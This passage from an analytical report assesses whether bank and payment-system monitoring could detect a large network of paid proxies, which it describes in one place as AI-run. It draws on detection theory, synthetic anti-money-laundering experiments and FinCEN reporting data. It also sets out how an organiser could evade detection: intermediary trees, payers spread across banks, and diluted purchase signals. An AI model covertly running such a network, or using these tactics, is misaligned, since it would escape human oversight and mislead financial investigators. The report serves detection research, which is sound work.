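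The scan needs far fewer links between proxies than the total count does. A random group of 1,000 accounts has only five internal links on average, but there are about 10^3432 ways to choose 1,000 accounts from a million. The alarm level must therefore be one that a random group would reach less than once in 10^3432 tries. The chance of finding m or more links where five are expected is at most e^−(m ln(m/5) − m + 5), which becomes small enough at about m = 1,650, or 3.3 internal links per proxy, since each link joins two proxies. The scan also produces a list of suspects, whereas the total count can only show that a network is present.

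The formula for very large N gives a slightly lower figure, about 3. *Community Detection in Sparse Random Networks* (Verzelen and Arias-Castro, 2013) lowers it to about 2.8 by also searching groups smaller than K. This helps because, when internal links are few, some proxies have none, and including them enlarges the search without adding evidence. The paper also proves that for small groups in sparse networks like this one, no test is fully reliable if the proxies average less than one internal link each. The internal links then connect the proxies only in separate fragments, which look much like those that arise by chance.

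Both tests improve greatly if the analyst can narrow the search. Suppose all 1,000 proxies are in a comparison group of 10,000 accounts, with the same q. That group has about 500 ordinary links, with a standard deviation of 22, so a simple count needs only 67 extra links, or 0.13 per proxy. The requirement falls a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for the pooled test of scores in the previous section, because the number of pairs shrinks with the square of the number of accounts. The real gain would be smaller, because people who opened accounts in the same town in the same month are more likely than strangers to know each other. If they were ten times as likely to share a link, the count would need about 0.4 extra links per proxy.

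### Why nobody can run the full search

No computer will ever check 10^3432 groups one at a time. Computer scientists have tried to establish whether a faster method exists.

The benchmark is the planted clique problem, in which each pair of accounts has a 50% chance of being linked, and a hidden group may have links between all its members. Among a million accounts, a fully linked group of 34 would almost never arise by chance, so an exhaustive search could detect one. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of N, the number of accounts. The known fast algorithms need a group of about √N members, or 1,000 in this case. The planted clique hypothesis, which is widely believed but unproved, is that no fast algorithm can do substantially better.

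Hajek, Wu and Xu (2018), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Community Detection on Random Graphs*, showed that if the planted clique hypothesis is true, detecting a planted dense subgraph is also hard in some cases. They found a fast way to convert a clique problem into a dense subgraph problem, so any fast test for dense subgraphs would also solve the clique problem. Their proof needs a stronger form of the hypothesis than usual, which covers every fixed density of links instead of only one half.

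The theorem covers groups in which p is a fixed multiple of q, with network density q = N^(−α) and group size K = N^β. The simple count works if β is above 1/2 + α/4. If β is between α and that value, an exhaustive scan would work but no fast test does. This range exists only when α is below 2/3, which for a million accounts means more than about 100 links per account. In sparser networks, no test does substantially better than the count.

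The example with ten links per account is sparser than that, and the theorem doesn't settle it. If p were only twice q, the 1,000 proxies would have ten links among them instead of five, and no test could detect the difference. At the scan's limit of 3.3 links per proxy, p is already about 330 times q, a ratio that can hardly be treated as a fixed multiple.

Fast methods can do better than the total count here. Verzelen and Arias-Castro also studied counting triangles, sets of three accounts that are all linked to each other. Chance produces about 167 triangles in the example, with a standard deviation of 13, and proxies with d internal links each add about d³/6. The increase reaches three standard deviations when d is about 6.1. A computer can count triangles quickly, since only about 50 million pairs of links meet at a common account. Counting loops of four accounts lowers the required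 d to about 5.4. These results don't make clear how close a fast test can get to 3.3.

The gap between exhaustive search and fast tests is wider if the analyst compares all pairs of accounts instead of recording a few links. Suppose a bank scores every pair on how similar the timing of their payments is, and pairs of proxies score slightly higher than other pairs. By the same reasoning as before, an exhaustive search could detect 1,000 proxies if their scores were only about 0.18 standard deviations higher. The thresholds in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) suggest that fast tests need a difference of roughly one standard deviation for this type of data.

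Choi and colleagues report that no test built from low-degree polynomials, which in effect combine counts of small patterns, can do better. They treat this as conjectural evidence about fast algorithms in general, because some fast algorithms are known to succeed on problems where such polynomials fail. Real similarity scores are also not independent. If A resembles B and B resembles C, then A probably resembles C, and a clustering program can use that.

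### Hubs and trees

The proxies in the running example never deal with each other, so a search for a dense group would find nothing. But they share a payer, whose links to the 1,000 proxies form what mathematicians call a star, a hub linked to points that have no links among themselves.

A star is easy to detect if ordinary accounts are all alike. When a million accounts average ten links each, the ordinary account with the most links has just under 30, while the hub has 1,000. But the star would be hard to detect from the total number of links, because its 1,000 extra links add less than half a standard deviation.

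*Optimal Detection of Planted Stars via a Random Energy Model* (Narang, Perkins and Wee, 2026) proves that finding the account with the most links is close to the best possible test for a star. In the denser networks it studies, a hub becomes detectable when its extra links exceed about √(2 × the average number of links × ln N). If a million accounts averaged 5,000 links each, the threshold would be about 370. Near the threshold, an analyst has a fair chance of identifying the hub but cannot identify even a fixed fraction of the accounts attached to it. An organiser who paid 370 proxies from a busy company's account might be exposed while most of the proxies remained hidden among the company's 5,000 ordinary contacts.

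The organiser can counter this by putting intermediaries between themselves and the proxies, which turns the star into a tree. For example, the organiser could pay ten people, who each pay ten more, and those 100 people could each pay ten of the 1,000 proxies. No account then has an extraordinary number of links.

*Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (Elimelech and Huleihel, 2025) works out which hidden shapes can be detected. In dense networks, whether a shape can be detected depends on only three features: its number of links (tested by the total count), the most links it has at any one account (tested by the busiest account), and the density of its densest part (tested by the scan). For shapes without a dense part, such as stars and trees, either a fast test works or no test does.

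They found that in a sparse network of N accounts, a star is detectable once its hub has more than about 16 ln N links, or 221 for a million accounts. They note that a better alarm level reduces the 16 to 2, which lowers the threshold to 28 links. If ordinary accounts have few links compared with the branching of a tree, even a small tree with limited branching can be detected, because chance rarely produces one. If they have many by comparison, the tree is detectable only when it is large enough to noticeably change the total number of links, which takes more than about √N links.

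The tree with ten branches at each step hides proxies poorly. Only about 54% of ordinary accounts have ten or more further links to pass money along, and the chance that a million ordinary accounts contain even one complete tree of this shape is well under one in a thousand. A program could search for such a tree level by level.

A tree with five branches at each step is much harder to detect, because about 96% of ordinary accounts already sit at the top of such a tree by chance. It adds about 1,250 links, or just over half a standard deviation of the total number of links. But it needs about 250 intermediaries for 1,000 proxies, and each intermediary has to be paid and trusted with money. Some intermediaries are also easier to spot because of the amounts they handle. Someone who funds five proxies handles $2,000 a month, but the eight accounts three levels above the proxies each receive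 $50,000 a month and pass nearly all of it on. An ordinary rule that flags money passing straight through an account might catch these eight accounts without any analysis of the network.

### Innocent hubs

The weakest assumption in these models is that ordinary accounts are all alike. Employers, landlords, charities and shops are also hubs. If 5,000 of the million accounts belong to organisations with more than 100 contacts each, a search for hubs returns those 5,000 along with the organiser, for a precision of 0.02%.

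The same difficulty arises in a harsher, semi-random model, where an adversary may delete any links outside the hidden shape before the analyst sees the data (*Recovery of Planted Subgraphs*, 2026). *Robust Detection of Planted Subgraphs in Semi-Random Models* (2025) shows that shapes whose links are spread thinly enough then become impossible to detect. The limit depends mainly on how likely an ordinary network is to contain the same shape already. A hub with 1,000 links therefore stands out among accounts that never exceed 30, but not in data that include a supermarket chain's payroll.

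An analyst could turn the hub into a dense group by adding a link between any two accounts with the same payer. The 1,000 proxies would then have 499,500 links among them. But every workforce would also become a dense group, so this doesn't help by itself.

A more useful check is whether people who share a payer also share something else. Suppose an obscure phone dealer has 10,000 customers among the million accounts. By chance, about ten of any 1,000 people paid by one company would be among them, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the 1,000 are proxies and even 50 of them buy there, the overlap is far too large to be a coincidence, though it may have an innocent explanation, such as a staff discount. The organiser can also weaken the signal by sending proxies to a large online shop. If 300,000 of the million already buy there, the expected overlap by chance is 300, and an extra 30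 or so buyers would not stand out.

### Tests for uneven networks

Statisticians have also built tests that allow for differences in activity. The scan test in *Detecting a planted community in an inhomogeneous random graph* (Bogerd, Castro and colleagues, 2020) gives each pair of accounts its own probability of a link and compares the number of links in a group with the number expected for those accounts. Twelve links where two were expected count for about ten times as much as 50 where 40 were expected, although the excess is ten in both cases. When the probabilities are unknown, the method estimates an activity level for each account and multiplies two accounts' levels to get their probability of a link. Bogerd and colleagues proved that in some settings no test can do much better. They acknowledge that the test isn't computationally practical, because it examines too many groups.

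This correction makes a payer harder to find. If the analyst estimates a hub's activity from its own links, the baseline for a hub with 1,000 links is about 1,000 links, so the star doesn't stand out. Tests of this kind can find a group whose members deal with each other too often, but not a lone payer with many unconnected payees.

*A practical test for a planted community in heterogeneous networks* (Yuan and Wen, 2021) presents a version that a computer can run. It compares the number of triangles with the number of six-account loops. The two should stay in a fixed relation, however unevenly activity is spread, unless the network contains a dense group. In simulated networks of 400 accounts, whose activity ranged from very low to very high, the test raised false alarms 3% of the time. When links inside the hidden group were seven times as likely as elsewhere, it detected a group of about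 80 accounts 93% of the time, but a group of about 40 only 33% of the time.

A group of 40 is still a tenth of that network, but 1,000 proxies are a thousandth of a million accounts. In Yuan and Wen's illustration of their theory, the group has to be larger than N^(3/4), where N is the number of accounts in the network. For a million accounts, that is about 32,000.

The test also found a dense group in each of three small real networks, of political books, dolphins and roads around the Chesapeake, with scores of 9.8, 4.2 and 6.5 against a threshold of 1.96. These results are probably correct, since dolphins do form groups, but nobody organised those groups. Bank customers have families, colleagues and neighbours, so the test would reject the hypothesis of "no dense group" for practically any bank. To find proxies, an analyst has to ask whether a group is denser than a family or workplace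 of the same size, and the theory gives no baseline for that comparison.

### Links that no single bank can see

These calculations assume that the analyst sees every link. If the million accounts and the 1,000 proxies are spread evenly over twenty banks, only about one in twenty of the links between proxies joins two customers of the same bank. If each bank analyses only payments between its own customers, an exhaustive scan at one bank would need about 2.1 visible links per proxy, which means about 43 per proxy in total, compared with 3.3 if one analyst had all the data. The simple count would need about 270 instead of 13.4. A later section covers how much banks gain in practice by combining their data.

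Hubs remain easier to detect under this kind of splitting. If a payer has 1,000 proxies spread evenly across 20 banks, each bank can see 50 payments arrive from the same outside account. To prevent this, the organiser could use 50 payers with 20 proxies each, one at every bank. Each receiving bank would then see only one payment from each payer. The payer's own bank would still see all 20 payments go out, but that is not many payees for one account.

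Partial access also makes the mathematics harder. *Fundamental Limits of Query-Based Subgraph Detection* (2026) considers an observer who can check only a limited number of pairs for links and must choose them all in advance. Earlier work on cliques, which the paper reviews, indicated that restricted access can widen the gap between what is detectable in principle and what a fast algorithm can detect. Investigators do not have to choose every pair in advance, because they can follow links outward from one confirmed proxy if the payer's bank cooperates.

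## Experiments on synthetic payment data

Researchers can test a detector more realistically than with these calculations by planting known criminals among simulated customers who have salaries, rents and shopping habits, then counting how many criminals it finds. They usually simulate the payments because no complete set of real payments with correct labels exists.

Privacy law and commercial secrecy prevent researchers from getting most bank data. Even with full access, nobody would know which real accounts are illicit, because a bank knows only about the launderers it has caught. A detector that flags an undiscovered launderer therefore appears to be wrong. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a study of 180 million transactions at an Italian bank. The study searched for only two laundering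 patterns and was not guaranteed to find every instance of them.

The AMLworld generator simulates people and companies that earn, shop and pay wages, some of which also have criminal income. It tracks every dollar of that income. If A pays B $100 of criminal money, B passes $50 of it to C, and C passes $25 to D, all three payments count as laundering. No investigator could label real payments this thoroughly. Experimenters can also hide all records except one bank's to measure what that bank misses by working alone.

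### Project Hertha

Project Hertha, which the BIS Innovation Hub published in June 2025, is the experiment most directly relevant to proxy networks. It compared what banks can find in their own customers' records with what the operator of a payment system can find in the payments between banks.

The team trained a model on anonymised bank records and used it to simulate a year of activity for an artificial population resembling the UK's. The simulation contained 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. The team then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of the accounts and 0.04% of the transactions were illicit. There were roughly nine illicit accounts per scheme and seven illicit payments per illicit account, while the average account made or received about 170 payments in the year.

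The main detector was XGBoost, a widely used program that learns from labelled examples by combining many small decision trees. It ran in three set-ups:

- Each bank used everything it held on its own customers, across all payment methods.
- The payment-system operator used only its sparse data on transfers.
- The operator sent the banks a risk score for each account, and the banks' detector learned from past cases when to rely on it.

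In every set-up, the detector flagged the 1% of accounts with the highest scores. Since about 1% of accounts were illicit, recall and precision were roughly equal. The team trained the detector on seven of the typologies over the first nine months and tested it on the last three months. The training data contained no labelled examples of the other three typologies, which the team used to test detection of new kinds of crime.

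| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known typologies | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New typologies | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| Overall | 44% | 39% | 49% |

For every 1,000 illicit accounts, the banks alone found about 440 and raised about 560 false alarms. With the operator's scores, they found about 490 and raised about 510 false alarms. The BIS Innovation Hub reports this as a 12% improvement and describes it as material but small. The operator alone came close to the banks' result without knowing anything about the customers, their cash or their card spending, which is arguably more surprising.

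The gain depended on how the banks used the scores. The operator's score alone gave worse results than the banks' own monitoring, and taking the higher of the two scores worked less well than training the detector to recognize when each was useful. That training needs a steady supply of investigated cases, and the operator needs the banks to report the outcomes.

The network-wide view helped most with schemes that involved many accounts inside the same payment system, namely fan-in, fan-out and gather-scatter (in which many accounts pay into one account that then pays out to many). Detection accuracy doubled for some schemes. The operator did considerably worse on schemes that involved few accounts or mixed transfers with cash. Average precision, which summarises precision over all possible flagging levels, ranged from close to zero for some schemes to around 90% for others. The running example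 of 1,000 proxies paid from one account is a large fan-out, so it is among the schemes that a payment system operator is best placed to detect, provided that all the payments go through that system.

The team also varied how many accounts the operator flagged. When the operator flagged only the riskiest 0.2%, 5% of its flags were false alarms. When it flagged the most accounts, it found 51% of the illicit ones, but 73% of its flags were wrong. The remaining figures in the table come from arithmetic. The last column shows the same detector's precision if only 0.01% of accounts were illicit, as in the earlier example of 10,000 proxies among 100 million accounts.

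| Accounts flagged in Hertha | Recall | Precision with 1% illicit | Precision with 0.01% illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 19% | 95% | 16% |
| 1% | 39% | about 39% | 0.6% |
| about 1.9% | 51% | 27% | 0.4% |

At the lower base rate, only the strictest setting would be of much use. About one in six alerts would then flag a real proxy, which is better than many banks manage today, but the detector would miss four-fifths of the network. These figures also assume that proxies look as suspicious as Hertha's launderers, and they probably look less so.

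### Schemes with no past examples

XGBoost is a supervised method, which learns from accounts already labelled as illicit or legitimate. Unsupervised methods use no labels and look for anything unusual. Hertha's unsupervised detector was Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the accounts at random according to their features and treats an account as anomalous if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

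On the payment system's data, the supervised detector found 39% of illicit accounts and the unsupervised one, Isolation Forest, found 6%. For the new typologies, they found 31% and 5%. Flagging 1% of accounts at random would find 1% of the illicit ones, so Isolation Forest did better than chance, but 92–95% of its flags were false. According to the Hub, this is because any rare pattern counts as an anomaly without labels, and most rare patterns are legitimate.

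This comparison matters more for an AI-run proxy network than Hertha's main result, because nobody has a set of confirmed cases to train on. The supervised detector caught 31% on new typologies, but these resembled the ones it was trained on. One was a "stack", in which money moves through successive layers of accounts, and a stack was also among the seven training typologies. All three shared warning signs with the training cases, such as large cash deposits, new accounts that abruptly change their behaviour, or large sums exchanged with the same people. A proxy who receives $400 a month and buys a phone shows none of these signs, except that the account is new. For a network of such proxies, 5% may be a better estimate than 31%, and even 5% could be too high.

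If the 1,000 proxies were among Hertha's 1.8 million accounts and an unsupervised detector found 5% of the proxies, its list of 18,000 flagged accounts would include 50 proxies, or one in every 360 accounts. An analyst who checked the list one account at a time would almost certainly never notice the network.

An analyst who sorted the same list by payer might notice the network. By chance, only about ten of any 1,000 accounts with a common payer would be on the list, so fifty would be far too many for a coincidence. This applies the pooled test to alerts instead of scores, and it could turn a nearly useless account-level detector into a fairly good network-level one. The analyst would still have to rule out innocent reasons for the excess, such as an employer that mostly hires students with new accounts. Isolation Forest scores how unusual each account is by itself, so its poor result in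 Hertha is only weak evidence against unsupervised methods that detect unusual groups.

In *AMLGENTEX*, Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors work when launderers change their methods. They simulated 100,000 accounts at 12 institutions over 16 weeks, with 1,850 of the accounts involved in laundering. The launderers used three patterns in the first half of the period and then switched to others. Detectors trained on the first half did worse as the test period moved later, recovered somewhat around the halfway point, and then declined again. They recovered because the new patterns began with fan-in and fan-out steps, which were already in the training data. As in Hertha, supervised detectors worked on new schemes to the extent that the schemes shared parts with those used in training.

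The same team also varied how many accounts had labels, and all the detectors got worse with fewer labels. Two graph neural networks, which score an account based partly on the accounts it transacts with, performed best and gained the most from extra labels. So the methods best suited to finding networks may also need the most confirmed past cases.

A better supervised model can recover some of the lost performance. Hertha tested a deep-learning model called UniTTab, which more than doubled the payment system's average precision on the new typologies, from 0.10 to 0.23. But most alerts were still wrong at most settings.

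### How much a wider view adds

An earlier experiment, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023), had much more dramatic results than Hertha. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses using 29 financial institutions in six countries, and planted two kinds of laundering in the data. In complex layering schemes, money spreads from a source through layers of accounts and gathers again at an end point, and the people involved, such as mules, keep a little at each layer as payment. In smurfing schemes, launderers use structuring to deposit cash before moving it on.

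The team compared detection using the data visible to one institution, within one country, and across all six countries. Conventional rules, applied by each institution to its own data, found at most 25% of the launderers. Machine-learning models found more than twice as many. A graph neural network using data from all six countries found about 80%.

In a second round, before pooling the data, the team encrypted or blurred it to protect customers' privacy. The best model found about 60% of launderers with national pooling and about 75% with cross-border pooling. Compared with the siloed rules, machine learning also cut false alarms by about 40% when each institution worked alone, about 75% with a national view and up to 80% with a cross-border one.

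The project's headline claim was that collaboration could find three times as much laundering with up to 80% fewer false alarms. That claim compares the best model, using the widest view of the data, with siloed rules, so it combines the effects of better software and better data. Replacing the rules with machine learning doubles the amount of laundering found. The wider view then raises recall from a little over 50% to 75% or 80%, an increase of about half. It has a larger effect on false alarms. For every 100 raised by the rules, siloed machine learning would raise 60 and the cross-border model about 20.

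This is the main reason that Hertha's gain looks so small. Hertha's banks already used machine learning, so the experiment measured only the second step. Several other differences probably widened the gap. Aurora used the same minimal payment data for every view, so a wider view always contained more information, whereas Hertha's banks had far more data about their customers than the payment system had. Aurora pooled transactions from six countries, including card payments and cash deposits, while Hertha covered one country's retail payments. Aurora's team also chose complex schemes because they were ideal for demonstrating network analysis, whereas Hertha's ten typologies included one with no network pattern and several that relied on cash.

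The published designs are not enough to determine how much each difference contributed. But the two experiments look much more alike if the comparison covers only the step from one bank to one country, with machine learning used at both levels. Aurora's recall rose from a little over 50% to about 60%, and Hertha's from 44% to 49%.

In Aurora, the cross-border model also recovered much more of a scheme's structure than institutions working alone, which found scattered members without seeing how they were connected. For a proxy network, recovering that structure could matter more than a few extra percentage points of recall, because investigators can easily dismiss fifty unconnected alerts about people with side incomes.

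Banks that collaborate without pooling their transactions seem to lose much of the benefit. Altman and colleagues compared three arrangements for the 30 busiest banks in their simulated data. Banks generally did better when they trained a shared model than when each trained its own. They improved more when they also combined their transactions into one graph.

Aurora's team tested federated learning, in which each institution trains a model on its own data and shares only the model updates. The method found more launderers than the siloed rules, but it could miss links between them. It reduced false alarms by only 40%, about the same as siloed machine learning. In experiments by Östman and colleagues, federated learning across 12 institutions helped slightly but performed well below the same models with pooled data.

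A shared model teaches each bank what laundering has looked like elsewhere. It does not show a bank with fifty proxies the other 950.

### Network models against simpler ones

Several experiments compare models that use the links between accounts with models that do not. The results are less one-sided than the theory might suggest. Most of the experiments use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low.

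In *TransXion*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of model on four synthetic datasets, including AMLworld and their own. The simpler models were XGBoost and LightGBM, a similar program. The table gives the best F1 score for each kind.

| Dataset | Tree models without links | Graph neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| AMLSim | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| AMLworld | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| SAML-D | 0.27 | 0.98 |
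| TransXion | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The graph neural networks performed best on three of the four datasets, often by a wide margin. But the tree models in this test were given only individual transactions, without the history of the account that made them, while the graph neural networks used both that history and the links to other accounts. The gap therefore overstates what links would add to ordinary account-level monitoring, which already uses an account's history.

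*Tide* (van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu, 2026) simulated about 7.6 million transactions among 8,000 people and their businesses. The tree models' inputs included features of the two accounts involved and of the timing of payments, such as the time since the last transaction. When 0.10% of transactions were illicit, the best tree model had an average precision of 78%, compared with 70% for the best graph neural network. When 0.19% were illicit, the figures were 85% and 76%.

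This suggests that some of the apparent advantage of network models comes from having more data on each account's own behaviour. It doesn't show that links are worthless, since Tide's schemes rely heavily on timing and many of them involve few people. Tide's developers also had no real data to check the schemes against.

The choice of features may matter more than the type of model. In AMLworld, tree models beat graph neural networks on every dataset where Altman and colleagues tried both, once a program had added features describing the surrounding graph, such as how many cycles a payment belonged to. In Tide, adding features from the same kind of program made the tree models much worse, and LightGBM's average precision fell from 78% to 21% in the dataset with less crime. Van den Beukel and colleagues think the generic features didn't match the patterns they had planted. An analyst looking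 for an unfamiliar proxy network would not know which features to add.

Detection was also much worse in the version of AMLworld where criminals launder less often and spread each scheme over a longer time. For the mid-sized datasets, the best F1 score was 0.28 in this quieter version, compared with 0.66 in the busier one. A detector trained on the busier data and then applied to the quieter data did better, at 0.37, but on the smallest dataset the same approach found essentially nothing without further training. The quieter version is probably more relevant to the running example, because the payments there are small, regular and slow.

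Among the experiments here in which a team built both the generator and the detector, the highest score is also the least informative. Huda, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *AMLNet*, generated 1.09 million transactions, of which 0.16% were laundering, and their detector reached an F1 score of 0.90, with 84% precision and 97% recall. They compare this favourably with AMLworld's 0.66, but the two detectors were tested on different data with different simulated criminals. Experts on the AMLNet project also used the detection results to adjust the generator. By the team's count, 85% of the laundering transactions involved unusual transaction volumes, which are among the easier signs for a bank to notice without any knowledge of the network.

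### The criminals in the simulations

The absolute detection rates depend heavily on how the data was built. Östman and colleagues tuned their simulation with the aim that 98% of a simple detector's alerts would be false, because banks report similar figures. The Tide team planned to disguise its schemes better if average precision exceeded 90%, which it treated as a sign that they were too easy to detect. The same family of graph neural networks scored 0.98 on SAML-D and 0.49 on TransXion. Hertha's 44% is therefore a poor estimate of how many launderers a real bank would catch, especially since Europol estimates that authorities recover less than 2% of illicit funds. Comparisons between detectors on the same data are more trustworthy.

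Even those comparisons concern crimes that experts already know about. Hertha's team based its schemes on published reports, academic work and advice from specialists, and gave each type of scheme several warning signs. The accounts in its fan-out schemes are new, receive large cash deposits, change their behaviour abruptly and deal with risky countries. Hired proxies who make ordinary purchases would produce the same fan-out pattern but lack most of these warning signs. Chen and colleagues found that information about customers, such as social and economic background, usually improved detection on their data because it exposed activity that was out of character. Such information would help less with proxies whose side income fits their circumstances.

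Hertha's schemes, however, have only about nine accounts each, and the statistical theory suggests that a network of 1,000 should be easier to detect if one observer can see enough of it. None of these experiments measured how detection changes as a single scheme grows from ten members to a thousand, which is close to the central question about proxy networks.

Some of the datasets also lack the innocent organisations that most resemble a proxy network. Hertha has no business accounts. Tide has employers, but each pays only one to three people, a limit its designers chose to keep the graph from becoming unrealistically dense. An account that pays 1,000 people would stand out in either simulation, but in a real payment system it might belong to a supermarket or a delivery company. Hertha's good results for fan-out schemes may therefore overstate how well proxy networks can be detected. AMLworld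 and Aurora include businesses that pay wages, but their published results don't show how often a detector mistakes a large payroll for laundering.

Finally, the planted criminals mostly don't adapt to the detector. Aurora's team assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time, and Östman and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated launderers don't learn from being caught. TransXion is a partial exception. When Chen and colleagues used a program to alter AMLworld's schemes to lower a detector's suspicion scores, one graph neural network's average precision fell from 0.64 to 0.51.

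Trials on real payments would settle some of these doubts. A second phase of the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, under way in July 2025, aims to run real-world tests that could lead to a pilot.

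## What deployed financial monitoring finds and misses

Existing bank monitoring covers far more payments than any simulation, but its accuracy is harder to measure because the payments aren't completely labelled. The public record consists mostly of totals, such as how many reports firms filed, how many cases involved a report, and how much money the authorities recovered. None of these totals is a detection rate, though people often quote them as if they were.

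### Reports and searches

In US fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), firms filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs), according to FinCEN. Other published totals may cover the calendar year, or only banks and credit unions, which filed 2.8 million of the SARs. Firms must file a CTR whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not they suspect anything. No proxy in the running example moves that much cash in a day.

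How useful the reports look depends on whether one starts from the cases or from the reports. At the FBI, 48% of active investigations in the organised drug crime programme were linked to a suspicious activity report (SAR) or currency transaction report (CTR), as were 39% in complex financial crime and 15% in international terrorism. In a survey of about 1,400 people who search the reports, 90% said the data helped them find new leads, although FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

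But across the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, only about 20,000 of the SARs filed that year, or 0.4%, named a subject of an FBI investigation. The share that matters to some investigation must be higher, because other agencies also use SARs and a report can become relevant years later. Still, SARs can appear in most tax-crime cases even though most SARs are never linked to a case.

Investigators can combine reports effectively once they have a case. For its 2025 awards, FinCEN received nominations for 37 successful prosecutions, in which investigators reviewed 16,172 reports, or about 437 per case. These are showcase cases, so an ordinary case probably involves far fewer reports. Most searches are probably much simpler. Of the 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, about 61.4 million came from federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems, and many of those were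 presumably automatic look-ups.

Reporting is also concentrated in a few firms, with the ten largest filers submitting about 45% of SARs in FY 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. This concentration could help with detection. The running example spreads its proxies evenly over twenty banks, but real people tend to use large banks. If an organiser let proxies keep their existing accounts, several hundred of them might be at the two or three largest banks.

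But a bank can find a network only in the payments it monitors. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) warns that firms sometimes install monitoring software without checking that the relevant transactions reach it. The worst known example is TD Bank, which pleaded guilty to US charges in October 2024. The Justice Department found that the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, including all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the system that carries most US wages. A proxy's $400 a month would probably arrive through that system. No detector could have found a network in the unmonitored payments, though TD's failure was extreme enough to bring a record penalty, so it is a poor guide to the average bank.

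### Pooling information between firms

Registered US institutions share information with each other, as described earlier, mainly under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. This section lets firms voluntarily share information about people and organisations they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from customer lawsuits for doing so. They may share names, accounts and transactions, but not a SAR or anything that would reveal that one exists.

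In fiscal 2024, 48,223 of about 4.7 million SARs, or 1%, cited information shared in this way. The number rose by 36% the next year, bringing the share to the 1.4% given earlier. About 1,690 firms cited shared information in each of the two years, so the growth came from more reports per firm. Fewer than a quarter of the firms registered in 2025 cited any shared information.

These numbers are an imperfect measure of sharing, because two banks may exchange information and decide there is nothing to report, or one may file a SAR without mentioning the exchange. Even so, most SARs probably describe what a single firm saw.

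Section 314(b) could work very well against the network of 1,000. If one bank notices that fifty of its customers have the same unfamiliar payer, it can contact the payer's bank, which sees all 1,000 payments leave the account. This takes one request and no special software. But the rule covers sharing information about suspects, so if no bank has connected its fifty proxies, none has a reason to ask.

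To encourage more information sharing, FinCEN issued guidance in September 2025 on sharing across borders. According to a summary by ICBA (2025), the trade association of US community banks, the guidance explains that the law generally does not prohibit exchanges with foreign institutions, provided that nobody discloses a SAR. Such exchanges would matter if the payer's account were abroad, but again only after someone had become suspicious.

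Singapore's COSMIC platform has a similar limit. The central bank launched it in April 2024 with six large commercial banks. A bank can share information about a customer once that customer shows enough warning signs. The platform initially covered three commercial banking risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and payments for weapons programmes. It is therefore better suited to exposing a shell company that pays proxies than to exposing the proxies themselves.

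Transaction Monitoring Netherlands came much closer to what the experiments on synthetic data tested. Five Dutch banks founded it in 2020 to combine their payment data, with customers' identities replaced by codes, and search for patterns that crossed from one bank to another, without any bank having to suspect someone first. But it covered only business customers, so its data would have shown a company paying out money but little of what the recipients did next.

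The Dutch banks decided in 2024 to wind down the joint monitoring, after the EU adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation that left little room for it. The regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows firms and authorities to form information-sharing partnerships and gives many countries a clearer legal basis for sharing. But the partners can exchange information only about customers who present a higher risk or whom they need to check for higher risk. The main reason for such limits is privacy. In 2022, the Dutch data protection authority had objected that a bill to extend joint monitoring would make mass surveillance by banks possible.

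That objection is especially hard to avoid with proxy networks, because if each proxy looks ordinary, a search that would find them has to include ordinary people. There don't seem to be published figures on how many networks either scheme found that its members would have missed alone, so we can't tell how much detection the Dutch banks gave up.

### What FinCEN finds when it combines reports

FinCEN can combine reports from different firms after receiving them, and it regularly publishes the results as trend analyses. FinCEN's *Human Smuggling* (2026) covers 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025, with about $4.9 billion in suspicious activity. FinCEN selected every report in which the filer had ticked a box for human smuggling or included a key term that FinCEN, in a 2023 alert, had asked firms to use.

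Every report in the analysis therefore came from a firm that already suspected smuggling. The study could show what these firms noticed, but not smuggling payments that nobody had recognised.

Money services businesses, such as money-transfer companies, filed 97% of the reports. These were some of the reasons they gave, and one report could include several.

| Reason for suspicion | Reports | Share of all 67,540 |
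|---|---|---|
| No verifiable family link between sender and recipient | 38,683 | 57% |
| Money sent to several unrelated recipients | 11,422 | 17% |
| Structuring | 7,477 | 11% |
| One sender paid many recipients | 3,169 | 5% |
| Many senders paid one recipient | 829 | 1% |

The last two rows are fan-out and fan-in, which should be the easiest patterns for a network-level detector to find. Firms rarely mentioned them. Perhaps smuggling payments seldom take these forms, since most involve one family paying for one journey, and the median report from a money services business was for only $3,560. But a clerk or a rule that examines one sender at a time would also miss most fan-in, so the small number of mentions doesn't show how common fan-in is.

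Small payments did not prevent detection when one bank looked at the whole pattern. It reported an account that had received money from more than 30 people in over 500 suspicious transactions averaging about $136. The customer had also withdrawn cash in amounts just below the reporting threshold, which an ordinary account-level rule could have caught. FinCEN doesn't specify whether the incoming payments or the withdrawals first attracted attention.

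The number of reports fell by 62% in 2025, when illegal border crossings also fell steeply, which is some evidence that the reports follow real activity. But the reports also depend heavily on the habits of a few companies. Three money services businesses filed 86% of the reports in that sector, and many filers used similar wording. If one of these companies changed its policy, the number of reports could change even if the amount of crime did not.

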